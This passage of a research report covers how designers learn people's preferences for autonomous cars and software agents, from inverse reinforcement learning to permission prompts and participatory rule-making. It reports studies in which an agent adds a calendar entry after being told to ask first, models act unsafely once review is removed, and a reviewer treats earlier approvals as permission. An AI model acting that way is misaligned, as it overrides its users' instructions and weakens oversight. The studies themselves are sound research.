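### Working backwards from actions to values

Computer scientists can infer preferences from behaviour more formally, using inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores each action, and a system learns to get high scores. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

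A common version assumes that people usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that a person in context c chooses action a is:

P(a given c) = exp(βR(a, c)) ÷ sum of exp(βR(a′, c)) over every available action a′

R is the reward, and β describes how reliably the person picks the action with the higher reward. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. The researcher looks for the R that makes the recorded actions most likely. With only two actions, the choice model is the same logistic model that researchers use for survey answers.

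Suppose Chloe, who as a passenger objects to anything above 0.25 g, drives herself to work. At 100 red lights, she brakes at 2 m/s² (0.2 g) 73 times and at 3 m/s² (0.3 g) 27 times. The log-odds, ln(73 ÷ 27), are about 1, so β multiplied by the difference in reward must also be about 1. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she has a weak preference for gentle braking and follows it carefully, or a strong one and follows it carelessly.

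A researcher can get around this by fixing β at 1 and measuring rewards on that scale. Emergencies pose a more serious difficulty. Suppose Chloe's reward falls by w points for each m/s² of braking and by v points for each percentage point of collision risk. This is the same kind of trade-off as in the choice experiment about the cardboard box and the child.

Her braking at red lights gives w = 1. But she stops safely whichever way she brakes, so the chance of a collision is zero for both actions and v has no effect on the result. Now suppose a child runs into the road. Braking at 2 m/s² would leave a 90% chance of hitting the child, and braking at 8 m/s² a 10% chance.

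| Value of v | Predicted share of gentle stops at red lights | Predicted chance of braking hard for the child |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% | 0.5% |
| 0.075 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 73% | Over 99.9% |

All three values of v fit Chloe's commute equally well, yet they imply opposite behaviour in the emergency. Data from another thousand red lights would not help distinguish them. The researcher needs data from situations in which gentle braking is dangerous, or has to assume a value for v.

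Recordings of real emergencies would fill the gap, but people in emergencies often can't do what they want. Suppose Chloe values hard braking 10 points above gentle braking when a child is in the road, and panic reduces her β from 1 to 0.2. She would brake hard 88% of the time. A researcher who kept β at 1 would conclude that she valued hard braking by only 2 points more. If she froze every time, the researcher would infer from the same calculation that she preferred to hit the child.

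Habit can mislead a researcher in the same way. A driver who learned to pump the brakes in an old car may still do it in a modern one, where it only lengthens the stop. A researcher can also go wrong by including actions the person couldn't take. If worn tyres prevent Chloe from braking harder than 6 m/s², a model that includes 8 m/s² among her options will treat her not choosing it as a dislike of hard braking.

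Traffic restricts people's options even on an ordinary drive. In a study of Californian freeway driving that Hoberock summarises, one driver's acceleration varied about a third more in heavy traffic than in light traffic. The driver presumably did not want a rougher ride in heavy traffic, but a model that ignored traffic would attribute the extra variation to the driver's preferences.

### People want a calmer driver than themselves

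Even a perfect account of how Chloe wants to drive might not describe how she wants to be driven. Basu's *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* explains that engineers who train cars on human demonstrations assume these show the best way to drive. On that assumption, a personalised car would copy its owner.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether owners would want an autonomous car to drive the way they do. They recruited 15 students, most aged 18 to 24, for two sessions in a driving simulator with a projection screen, steering wheel and pedals but no motion. In the first, the students drove a 9.6-mile route that included lane changes, merges and turns.

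In the second session they were passengers, and for each of four driving tasks they experienced four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving, without knowing that one of the recordings was theirs. The researchers had changed the scenery and the order of the tasks and smoothed the steering on the expressway, because some people in a pilot test had recognised their own struggles with the simulator's controls.

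The researchers gave each style a defensiveness score, which combined measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns. The students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was most like their own driving, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but at only 0.40 with that of their actual style.

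One explanation is that people have a flattering picture of their own driving and want the car to match it. But the students gave both ratings after the same ride, so some may have liked a style first and then decided it was like their own.

The preference for defensive driving was not universal. Six of the 15 students never preferred a different style to their own, and the difference between the students' chosen style and their own was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks. In another task, changing lanes around a slowing car and merging back, the students' average choice was slightly more aggressive than their own driving. One student complained that the car had left more room than they would have, although the recording was of that student's own driving. The experiment offered only four styles, so it shows which of those the students liked best but not what style they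 would have designed for themselves.

Later studies found similar results. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove on a simulated motorway and then adjusted how an automated car drove on it, this time in a simulator that moved. The automated driving they settled on was slower and smoother than their own, kept nearer the centre of the lane and left longer gaps. Some of that difference may come from the software, because participants could adjust speed and following distance but not how well the car kept to its lane.

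Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, surveyed 352 people about their own driving and what they expected from a self-driving car. On a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive), they averaged 0.48 for themselves and 0.38 for the car. They wanted the car to drive more calmly than they said they drove, whereas the students in the simulator wanted it to match how they thought they drove. Trust may explain part of this difference between the studies, since the survey found no significant gap between the two scores among people who said they trusted self-driving cars. A setting that suits a nervous first-time passenger could therefore feel too timid a year later, if that person has come to trust the car.

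For routine driving, these results make a driver's own record a poor guide to how she wants to be driven. If Chloe brakes at 3 m/s² at a quarter of her red lights, that does not contradict her limit of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) as a passenger, because she is not the one in control then. The studies did not test emergencies, where a more defensive car might brake earlier, brake harder or both.

### Showing an AI a choice or telling it a rule

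Choices are more useful when the person makes them in the same role and situation in which the AI will later act. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with gambles. 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure payment or an 80% chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and afterwards made 13 new choices themselves. Any of these decisions, including the AI's, could determine the person's bonus, so people had a reason to write good instructions.

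The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions. The first matched 74% of the person's later choices and the second matched 71%. With no information about the person, the model matched 65%, so the choices added about nine percentage points and the instructions about six. The difference between the two copies is less than half a question in 13, but it is large relative to these gains. Choices on two well-chosen lottery pairs were enough to match the instructions' accuracy.

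Most of the gap seems to come from people's difficulty in describing what they wanted. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a person's first 13 choices, another copy of Claude that followed those instructions matched 73% of choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's averaged 239.

Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better agent, which was not significantly better than chance. A company that lets users decide whether to describe or demonstrate their preferences shouldn't assume they will know which works better.

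When choices and instructions conflict, the one an agent follows also depends on the model. Ellis and Huang gave a third agent both the choices and the instructions, and looked at the cases where the first two agents had disagreed. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A designer who supplies both should therefore say which takes priority, or the answer will depend on which model the company uses.

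The advantage of choices may not carry over to emergencies. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, but a child in the road is very different from a red light. Chloe can write "brake as hard as you can if someone is in danger" without having been in that situation, but her record of routine choices contains nothing equivalent.

Written preferences do need to be specific, though. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 AI models. Participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. They then talked to the models, several of which answered the same opening message, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

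Length, which the opening survey had not mentioned, was one of the strongest influences on the ratings. Among answers to the same message, each additional standard deviation of length went with a rating 5.6 points higher. People's stated priorities did little to predict which measurable features they would reward. The researchers had a measure for each of seven qualities, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words as a rough measure of factual content, and caution phrases as a measure of safety. On average across the seven, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reward its measure significantly more.

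However, people who cared relatively more about a quality tended to give higher ratings to models that *other* participants considered strong on it. They seem to have recognised the quality even though the researchers' word counts did not capture it well.

Specific requests were more informative about specific features. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. By analogy, a car company's engineers learn more about how a passenger wants the car to brake if she says "start slowing down earlier at crosswalks" than if she says she values safety.

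Learning from each person's own ratings helped surprisingly little. A general model put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Personal information added at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model added 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they valued features such as length, but most had only about six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated a person's preferences separately from two halves of those conversations, the estimates barely correlated (0.02).

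Two choices were enough to be useful in the lottery experiment because Ellis and Huang had picked lotteries that separated people with different attitudes to risk, whereas two chatbot answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy and much else at once. A car company is therefore likely to learn more from a few deliberately different test stops than from weeks of uncontrolled riding. The chatbot ratings were also only loosely revealed preferences, because giving an answer 40 points instead of 60 had few consequences for the rater.

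### What people do in a real dilemma

If routine behaviour can't reveal what people prefer in emergencies, designers have to rely on hypothetical questions, so it matters whether people would act on their answers. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this at Ghent University. Each of 192 students entered a laboratory with two cages connected to an electroshock machine. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds five mice in one cage would receive a painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

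Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do. 34% said they would let the five mice be shocked, but only 16% of the students in the laboratory did so. People were therefore more willing to intervene in the real situation than the hypothetical answers suggested. If the same applied to emergencies on the road, surveys would underestimate support for a car that takes drastic action to reduce total harm.

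The students had also answered ten hypothetical dilemmas beforehand, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. These answers predicted what the second group said about the mice but did not significantly predict what the first group did. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

That conclusion was too strong. Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data and found that, across both groups, people's earlier answers did predict their decisions. The strength of this link did not differ significantly between the real and the hypothetical situation. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ, particularly when one group has only 83 people.

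The students may also have only partly believed the laboratory situation was real. They said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come, although only 12 were completely certain and most had felt very uncomfortable.

A later experiment removed that doubt by giving real shocks to people. As Bostyn describes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, participants answered hypothetical dilemmas and came to the laboratory two weeks later, where they met three volunteers wearing electrodes. Two of the volunteers would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. An early version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, reports 438 participants. This time the hypothetical answers predicted what people did, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

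Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same decision again. According to the later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, about a third switched, mainly to share the pain more equally. Bostyn adds that the first decision did not help to predict the second. Both statements can be true if the same option was the majority choice both times. For example, if everyone had an independent 79% chance of choosing that option each time, about a third would switch.

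A person's emergency preferences may change after an emergency, so preferences stored in advance can become outdated. Suppose a passenger agrees that the car may brake hard enough to hurt her if that protects a pedestrian. After this has happened once, she may feel that she has taken her share of the harm and that somebody else should bear the next one. A rule that treats every emergency as the first would not account for this. The car's owner could ask her again after any serious incident, preferably not on the same day.

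The experiment shows that an outcome can change people's minds, but it doesn't show whether their preferences change over time when nothing happens. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people for emergency instructions, wait several months and ask again. Until someone does this for cars or software agents, it is sensible to give such instructions an expiry date.

The laboratory dilemmas were also about who should be hurt, which is a different question from how hard a car may brake. The students with the mice had 20 seconds to think, which is partly an advantage for a designer because their decision was less likely to be a reflex than a driver's reaction to a child in the road.

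### Which evidence to use for which limit

The best source depends on whether people have had a real opportunity to choose in the situation that the limit will cover.

| What the designer wants to know | Where to start | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Braking limit at red lights | Settings that passengers choose over many rides | Ratings of stops outside the range of the settings |
| Everyday driving style | Comparisons between rides taken as a passenger | Whether the choice changes as trust grows |
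| Braking limit when a child runs out | Simulated or described emergencies that state the likely outcome | Interviews after real emergency stops |
| What to do in a situation nobody has met before | Specific written instructions | The person's reaction to examples of what the AI would then do |

Recordings of people driving themselves are useful for describing traffic and finding situations worth testing, but they do not appear as a starting point and should not be used to set a passenger's limits.

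A designer can also combine the sources in one calculation. In methods Basu developed, people compare pairs of car journeys and say which they prefer and why, and the reward function can change with the surroundings. In simulations and user studies, these richer questions recovered preferences more accurately than simple comparisons. Researchers could use such comparisons to gather the information about emergencies that ordinary rides lack.

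Suppose the settings passengers choose at real red lights give w = 1, with β still fixed at 1. The same passengers then compare two simulated stops for a child, one at 2 m/s² with a 30% chance of a collision and one at 6 m/s² with a 10% chance. If 88% prefer the harder stop, the log-odds are 2. The model's difference in reward between the two stops is −4 + 20v, and setting this equal to 2 gives v = 0.3.

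This assumes that people choose as reliably in the simulator as in the car. The designer can check this by including the red-light choice in the simulator too. If 62% choose the gentler stop there, compared with 73% in the car, the log-odds are about 0.5 instead of 1, so β in the simulator is 0.5. The equation becomes 0.5 × (−4 + 20v) = 2, and v rises to 0.4. Passengers would then accept an extra 1 m/s² of braking for every 2.5-percentage-point reduction in the chance of hitting the child.

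The correction can account only for differences in how noisy the two sources are. If most people chose the harder stop at the simulated red light and the gentler one in the real car, no positive value of β could reconcile the two results. People might not feel the discomfort of a hard stop in the simulator, or they might be choosing what they think a good driver would choose. The designer would need to find out which before using any of the simulator answers about the child.

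## How much a software agent may do without asking

A software agent that books hotels, buys groceries, deletes files or sends emails can usually ask its owner first, and its designer has to decide when it must. For such an agent, the threshold is the point where it must stop and ask. The owner has to answer too many questions if that point comes too early, and the agent does things the owner would have forbidden if it comes too late.

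### What moves the threshold

The right place for the threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, what a delay would cost, and who bears the result. A simple comparison covers the first three. The agent should ask when:

chance of a mistake × loss that nobody can recover > cost of interrupting the owner + expected cost of the delay

Suppose an agent is 98% sure that it has found the hotel its owner wants, and that a question costs her about €1 worth of attention. If she can cancel for free, a wrong booking costs her perhaps €5 in trouble. The expected loss is 10 cents, so the agent should book. If the room costs €300 and is non-refundable, the expected loss is €6 and the agent should ask. But if there is also a one-in-four chance that a €40 discount will expire before she replies, the expected cost of asking rises to €11, and the agent should book.

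The calculation leaves out losses to anyone else, such as a colleague who is paying for the room.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) divide the danger of an action more finely, into six features: how harmful its direct result is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable those are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect, and whether anyone can reverse it. Starting from 157 recorded agent tasks, they changed one feature at a time and had 20 AI models choose the next action. When they removed the chance of review, models acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases they had handled safely in the original version. A designer therefore can't count on a model to become more careful when nobody can review its action.

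The six features do not include the consequences of delay, so an agent tuned on such a test could learn when acting is dangerous and still not recognise that a delay would do harm.

### Where to put the checks in a long task

An agent planning a trip may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. For *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, including travel booking and image editing. Such agents generally run to the end before the user checks anything, and seven of the eight participants disliked this. In one typical error, the agent's log recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th.

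Participants usually handled errors in the same order. They looked at the final result, went through the history from the beginning to find the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers call this confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo, and built a model that places checks so as to minimise the total expected time. If the user last verified step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time for that stretch is:

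time to confirm + Σ P(first error at step m) × (time to diagnose steps i+1 to m + time to correct + time to redo steps m to j)

The sum covers steps i+1 to j. The full model adds the expected time for the remaining steps, and an algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from each position.

For an eight-step shopping task, Zhou and colleagues assumed that the agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time and needs 20 seconds to redo one. Suppose that confirming takes 10 seconds and diagnosis 5 seconds per step, and that redone steps always come out right. Leaving out the time to type corrections, the expected time for checks and repairs is then:

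| When the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 105 seconds |
| After every two steps | 76 seconds |
| After every four steps | 74 seconds |
| Only at the end | 91 seconds |

Checking the agent's work very often or very rarely is slow, but checking every two steps takes about as long as checking every four. A designer may therefore get close to the best schedule without a precise estimate of the agent's accuracy.

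Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Average completion time fell from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds with intermediate checks, a reduction of 13.5%. The reduction was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, intermediate checks made the task 4.5% slower. Even so, 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

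The saving in everyday use is probably smaller, because every trial in this comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and in those runs the extra checks would only take up time.

The model also considers only time. It implies that an agent that is almost never wrong should almost never ask, even before actions that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a folder or sending an email. Zhou and colleagues suggest accounting for money and risk as well, and exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Users' instincts may not be enough to decide where these checks should go. Many participants thought shopping was too trivial to need much checking, although agents often failed at it.

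### What people would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want it to do if it could do the whole thing. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). The average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 2.07 for personal finance and 1.51 for mental health.

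Answers about finance were sharply divided, which the average does not show. In 17% of answers, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 18.7% they wanted it to do nothing. Any single default for payments will therefore be wrong for many owners.

People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, it made no significant difference how much a task affected the well-being of people the participants cared about. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that owners will ask for tighter limits when the result affects someone else.

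Respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement also described how the AI should work. Many wanted it to do most of the work but leave the final decision to them. One wanted an appointment-booking agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly reserved a right to review, choose or veto, but other respondents may have taken that right for granted, since the question was about how the AI should do the task and did not mention when it should stop.

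Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, looked at what happens when an agent oversteps. They showed 30 students and professionals logs of agents working for fictional users over a simulated week. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks first. On day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports it afterwards. The session is correct and does not conflict with anything.

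On average, trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to going against them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. In logs where the agent behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants considered the agent's last action appropriate.

The user in the calendar log had stated the rule twice, so participants were reacting to an agent that had both acted without asking and broken an instruction. Calendar owners who had never given an instruction might be more forgiving, or they might be less forgiving because, unlike the participants, they would have their own calendars affected.

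An agent can often do part of a task without asking and leave the rest to its user. Oh and colleagues distinguish between preparing something, suggesting it and carrying it out. Their participants accepted correct help in only 26.7% of cases when it competed with work in progress, but in 97.8% when the agent did the work overnight, even if the result needed correcting in the morning. An agent could compare hotels and fill in the booking form while its owner sleeps, then leave her to submit it. But current models are poor at judging how far to go. In the paper's simulated tests, Claude Opus 5, which had the highest overall score for doing useful work, matched the user's preferred level of initiative 52.4% of the time.

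### When approval becomes a habit

Coding agents provide the best record of how people respond to requests for permission, because many of them ask before running commands. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a week of data from the command-line version of Amazon's coding agent. The agent asked before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of these requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched the requests off from the start.

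The figures for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, are similar. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests and start 25% of sessions with these requests switched off. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put approvals at 93%. For OpenAI's Codex, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The paper warns that such interruptions frustrate people into giving the agent full access.

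Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that edits a draft, but it fails if the agent sends the draft before the user notices a mistake.

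A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all requests are harmless. To find out whether people would stop a harmful one, Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The company was arguing for an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Real users may therefore be more careful than these figures suggest.

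A user's approval is weak evidence that a request is safe if the user misses most dangerous requests. Suppose that one request in 100 is dangerous and that users approve 98% of the safe ones. If they catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, an approved request still has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% before review. If they caught 90%, the chance would fall to 0.1%. Extra checks during a long task have the same weakness, because the model used to schedule them assumes that users will notice an error when the agent asks them to look.

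Scrutiny may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of code written by humans did not rise over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

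An agent that treated these clicks as revealed preferences would conclude that its owner accepts almost anything. It could also take a single approval to cover more than the user meant. Anthropic found that when its automatic reviewer allowed a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" of a software project may mean only the copies on their own computer.

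People seem to think harder about approving a whole plan than about approving a single step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, but the gap still suggests that an agent will learn more from one question about a whole task than from 50 questions about its steps.

### Questions the owner cannot answer yet

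Even an attentive owner may not know how to answer an agent's questions. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that designers wrongly treat users as experts who have complete preferences and only need to be asked. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can state a budget, but may never have heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), which affects where the boots are safe to use.

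A scheme from economics divides the features of a product into three kinds. People can state a preference about search features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For experience features they first need to see examples, and for credence features they first need an explanation. In a study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

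Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark called CoShop to test whether AI models give this kind of help. A model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, based only on the features it has learned about. The model succeeds if the shopper picks the target, an item that a real person had bought or rated highly.

The best success rates among the five models tested were 56% for clothes, 46% for films and 20% for books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could uncover every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences could be uncovered only with examples or explanations. The models asked many questions but typically gave no explanations.

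Newer models may do better. The benchmark also fixes the user's preference in advance, so it measures how well a model uncovers a hidden preference rather than how well it helps someone form a new one. A real shopper might want different boots depending on which examples the agent showed. An agent that helps its owner form preferences about its own powers could steer her towards giving it more, so the designer should choose the examples and explanations with care.

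An owner deciding what an agent may do with her bank account has the same difficulty as the shopper. She can probably say how large a payment must be before she wants to know about it. She may need to see a month of alerts before she can say how many false alarms she would put up with. She may also need someone to explain that the bank can release a payment it has held but cannot always recover one it has sent.

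### A suspicious transfer at 3 a.m.

Suppose that the household agent described earlier spots its suspicious €2,400 payment at 3 a.m. and messages the owner, who is asleep.

If the transfer is due at noon, the situation is routine and the agent should wait, because the owner will see the message at breakfast and decide. If the transfer leaves at 3:10 a.m. and nobody can recall it, waiting for an answer means letting the money go. The agent could instead ask the bank to hold the payment until 9 a.m., or block it permanently.

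Blocking a genuine payment costs the owner €100, as before. Say that holding one causes €10 of inconvenience. Say also that there is a one in five chance that the owner won't answer before the hold runs out, in which case the bank sends the money. If p is the chance of fraud, the expected costs in euros are:

- waiting: 2,400p
- holding: 10(1 − p) + 0.2 × 2,400p
- blocking: 100(1 − p)

| Chance of fraud | Wait | Hold until 9 a.m. | Block permanently |
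|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €24 | €15 | €99 |
| 10% | €240 | €57 | €90 |
| 50% | €1,200 | €245 | €50 |

Holding is cheapest when the chance of fraud is between about 0.5% and 16%. Above 16%, the risk that the owner sleeps through the hold makes a permanent block cheaper. These figures leave out the landlord's possible loss.

The designer could have asked her in advance, "Should the agent check with you before it changes a payment?" Many owners would say yes. The agent would then check, get no reply and let the money go, which is the most expensive of the three options at a 10% chance of fraud. "May the agent act in an emergency?" is no better, because it leaves open whether acting includes cancelling the rent. A useful question has to establish what the agent should do if she doesn't answer:

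*If a payment of more than €500 to a new account looks like fraud and would leave before you can reply, may the agent hold it until 9 a.m.? About nine in ten of these payments will turn out to be genuine. If you still haven't replied by then, should the agent release the payment or cancel it?*

If she chooses to cancel, the expected cost of a hold at a 10% chance of fraud falls from €57 to €27. She might still prefer to release the money, for example because she often pays new suppliers who won't ship until it arrives.

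## Involving affected people in writing the rules

The question about the suspicious payment left the owner little to decide, because the designer had already chosen the situation, the €500 minimum and the two things the agent could do if she didn't answer. The landlord waiting for the rent had no say. If the owner and the landlord had both helped write the rule, the landlord might have suggested that tenants register a new landlord's account when they sign the lease, so that the agent wouldn't mistake the rent for fraud.

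Surveys, test rides and records of behaviour measure how people react to situations and options that a researcher has chosen. When affected people take part in writing the rules, they help decide which situations a rule should cover, what the AI could do in them and how to settle disagreements.

### From consultation to ownership

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four modes of participation by how much people can decide. The table applies them to a driverless minibus.

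| Mode | What affected people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences about options the designers chose | Rank three braking settings |
| Include | Discuss those options with each other | Debate the three settings and the reasons for each |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Propose that the bus stay put until standing passengers are holding on |
| Own | Decide on the process as well as the result | Decide who takes part, what they discuss and whether the bus should run |

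Ownership may not be the right goal for every project, and a project can mix modes of participation. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a framework for journalism, maps participation on a board by depth and scope, so that several forms can coexist.

Delgado and colleagues used their four modes to review 80 papers that reported participatory methods in AI design. Most projects stayed close to consultation. Participants helped to shape the user interface in all 80, but they could influence the model itself in only eight, for example what it optimised for or its decision thresholds. Braking limits and triggers are choices of this kind, so under common practice engineers would set them. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 projects, and only 18 projects involved the same people more than once. Participants could not rule out AI in any of the projects, partly because the review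 covered only projects that had set out to build it.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Many had wanted to give participants more influence but lacked the time, money or management support. One pointed out that children affected by a system were stakeholders too, but had no say because the law does not allow them to make such decisions. For the same reason, the child who runs into the road has no say in writing the rules.

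### Voting through a model of one's own judgement

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave participants unusually direct control over an algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Staff chose the recipient of each donation themselves, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly, but sending more of it to the neediest places could make volunteers drive further.

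The researchers recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Fifteen of these 23 completed all the individual sessions, which were spread over a year. The process had five steps:

1. The researchers chose eight factors that people connected with the charity had mentioned in earlier interviews about fairness, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since the last donation.
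2. Each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get the food. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each factor.
3. Participants who wanted to could also write their own rule by giving points to each factor.
4. Participants compared their two models, without being told which was which, and picked the one that better represented their views. Ten chose the model learned from their answers and five chose their written rule.
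5. For each new donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combined the rankings.

Under the Borda rule, each model gives m − k points to the recipient it ranks kth out of m. Suppose a volunteer's model ranks three pantries in the order A, B, C and a donor's model ranks them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 2 + 0 points, B gets 1 + 2 and C gets 0 + 1, so B receives the food.

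Participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought this should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members shared their group's votes, so each had about eight times as much influence as a donor.

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm in a simulation using 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% when staff had chosen. More food also went to poorer areas, without making deliveries less efficient. In the tool the researchers built, a staff member would still make the final choice from the algorithm's top 12 suggestions, and nearly all the participants were glad of this.

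The process also showed staff that some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives, which staff had assumed mattered most to volunteers.

The way people built their models affected what they seemed to want. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poorer areas, but she favoured short journeys when choosing between pairs of options, because the pairs reminded her of day-to-day operations. She kept the model based on her choices. A passenger might give one braking limit when writing a general rule and another when comparing particular stops, so it is worth asking her both ways and showing her any conflict.

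### Turning public statements into training principles

WeBuildAI took several hours of each participant's time, which makes it hard to use with large numbers of people. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked much less of each person in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Constitutional AI trains a language model to follow a written list of principles (a "constitution"), and they had members of the public supply the principles.

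The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they judged offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

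Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' support:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

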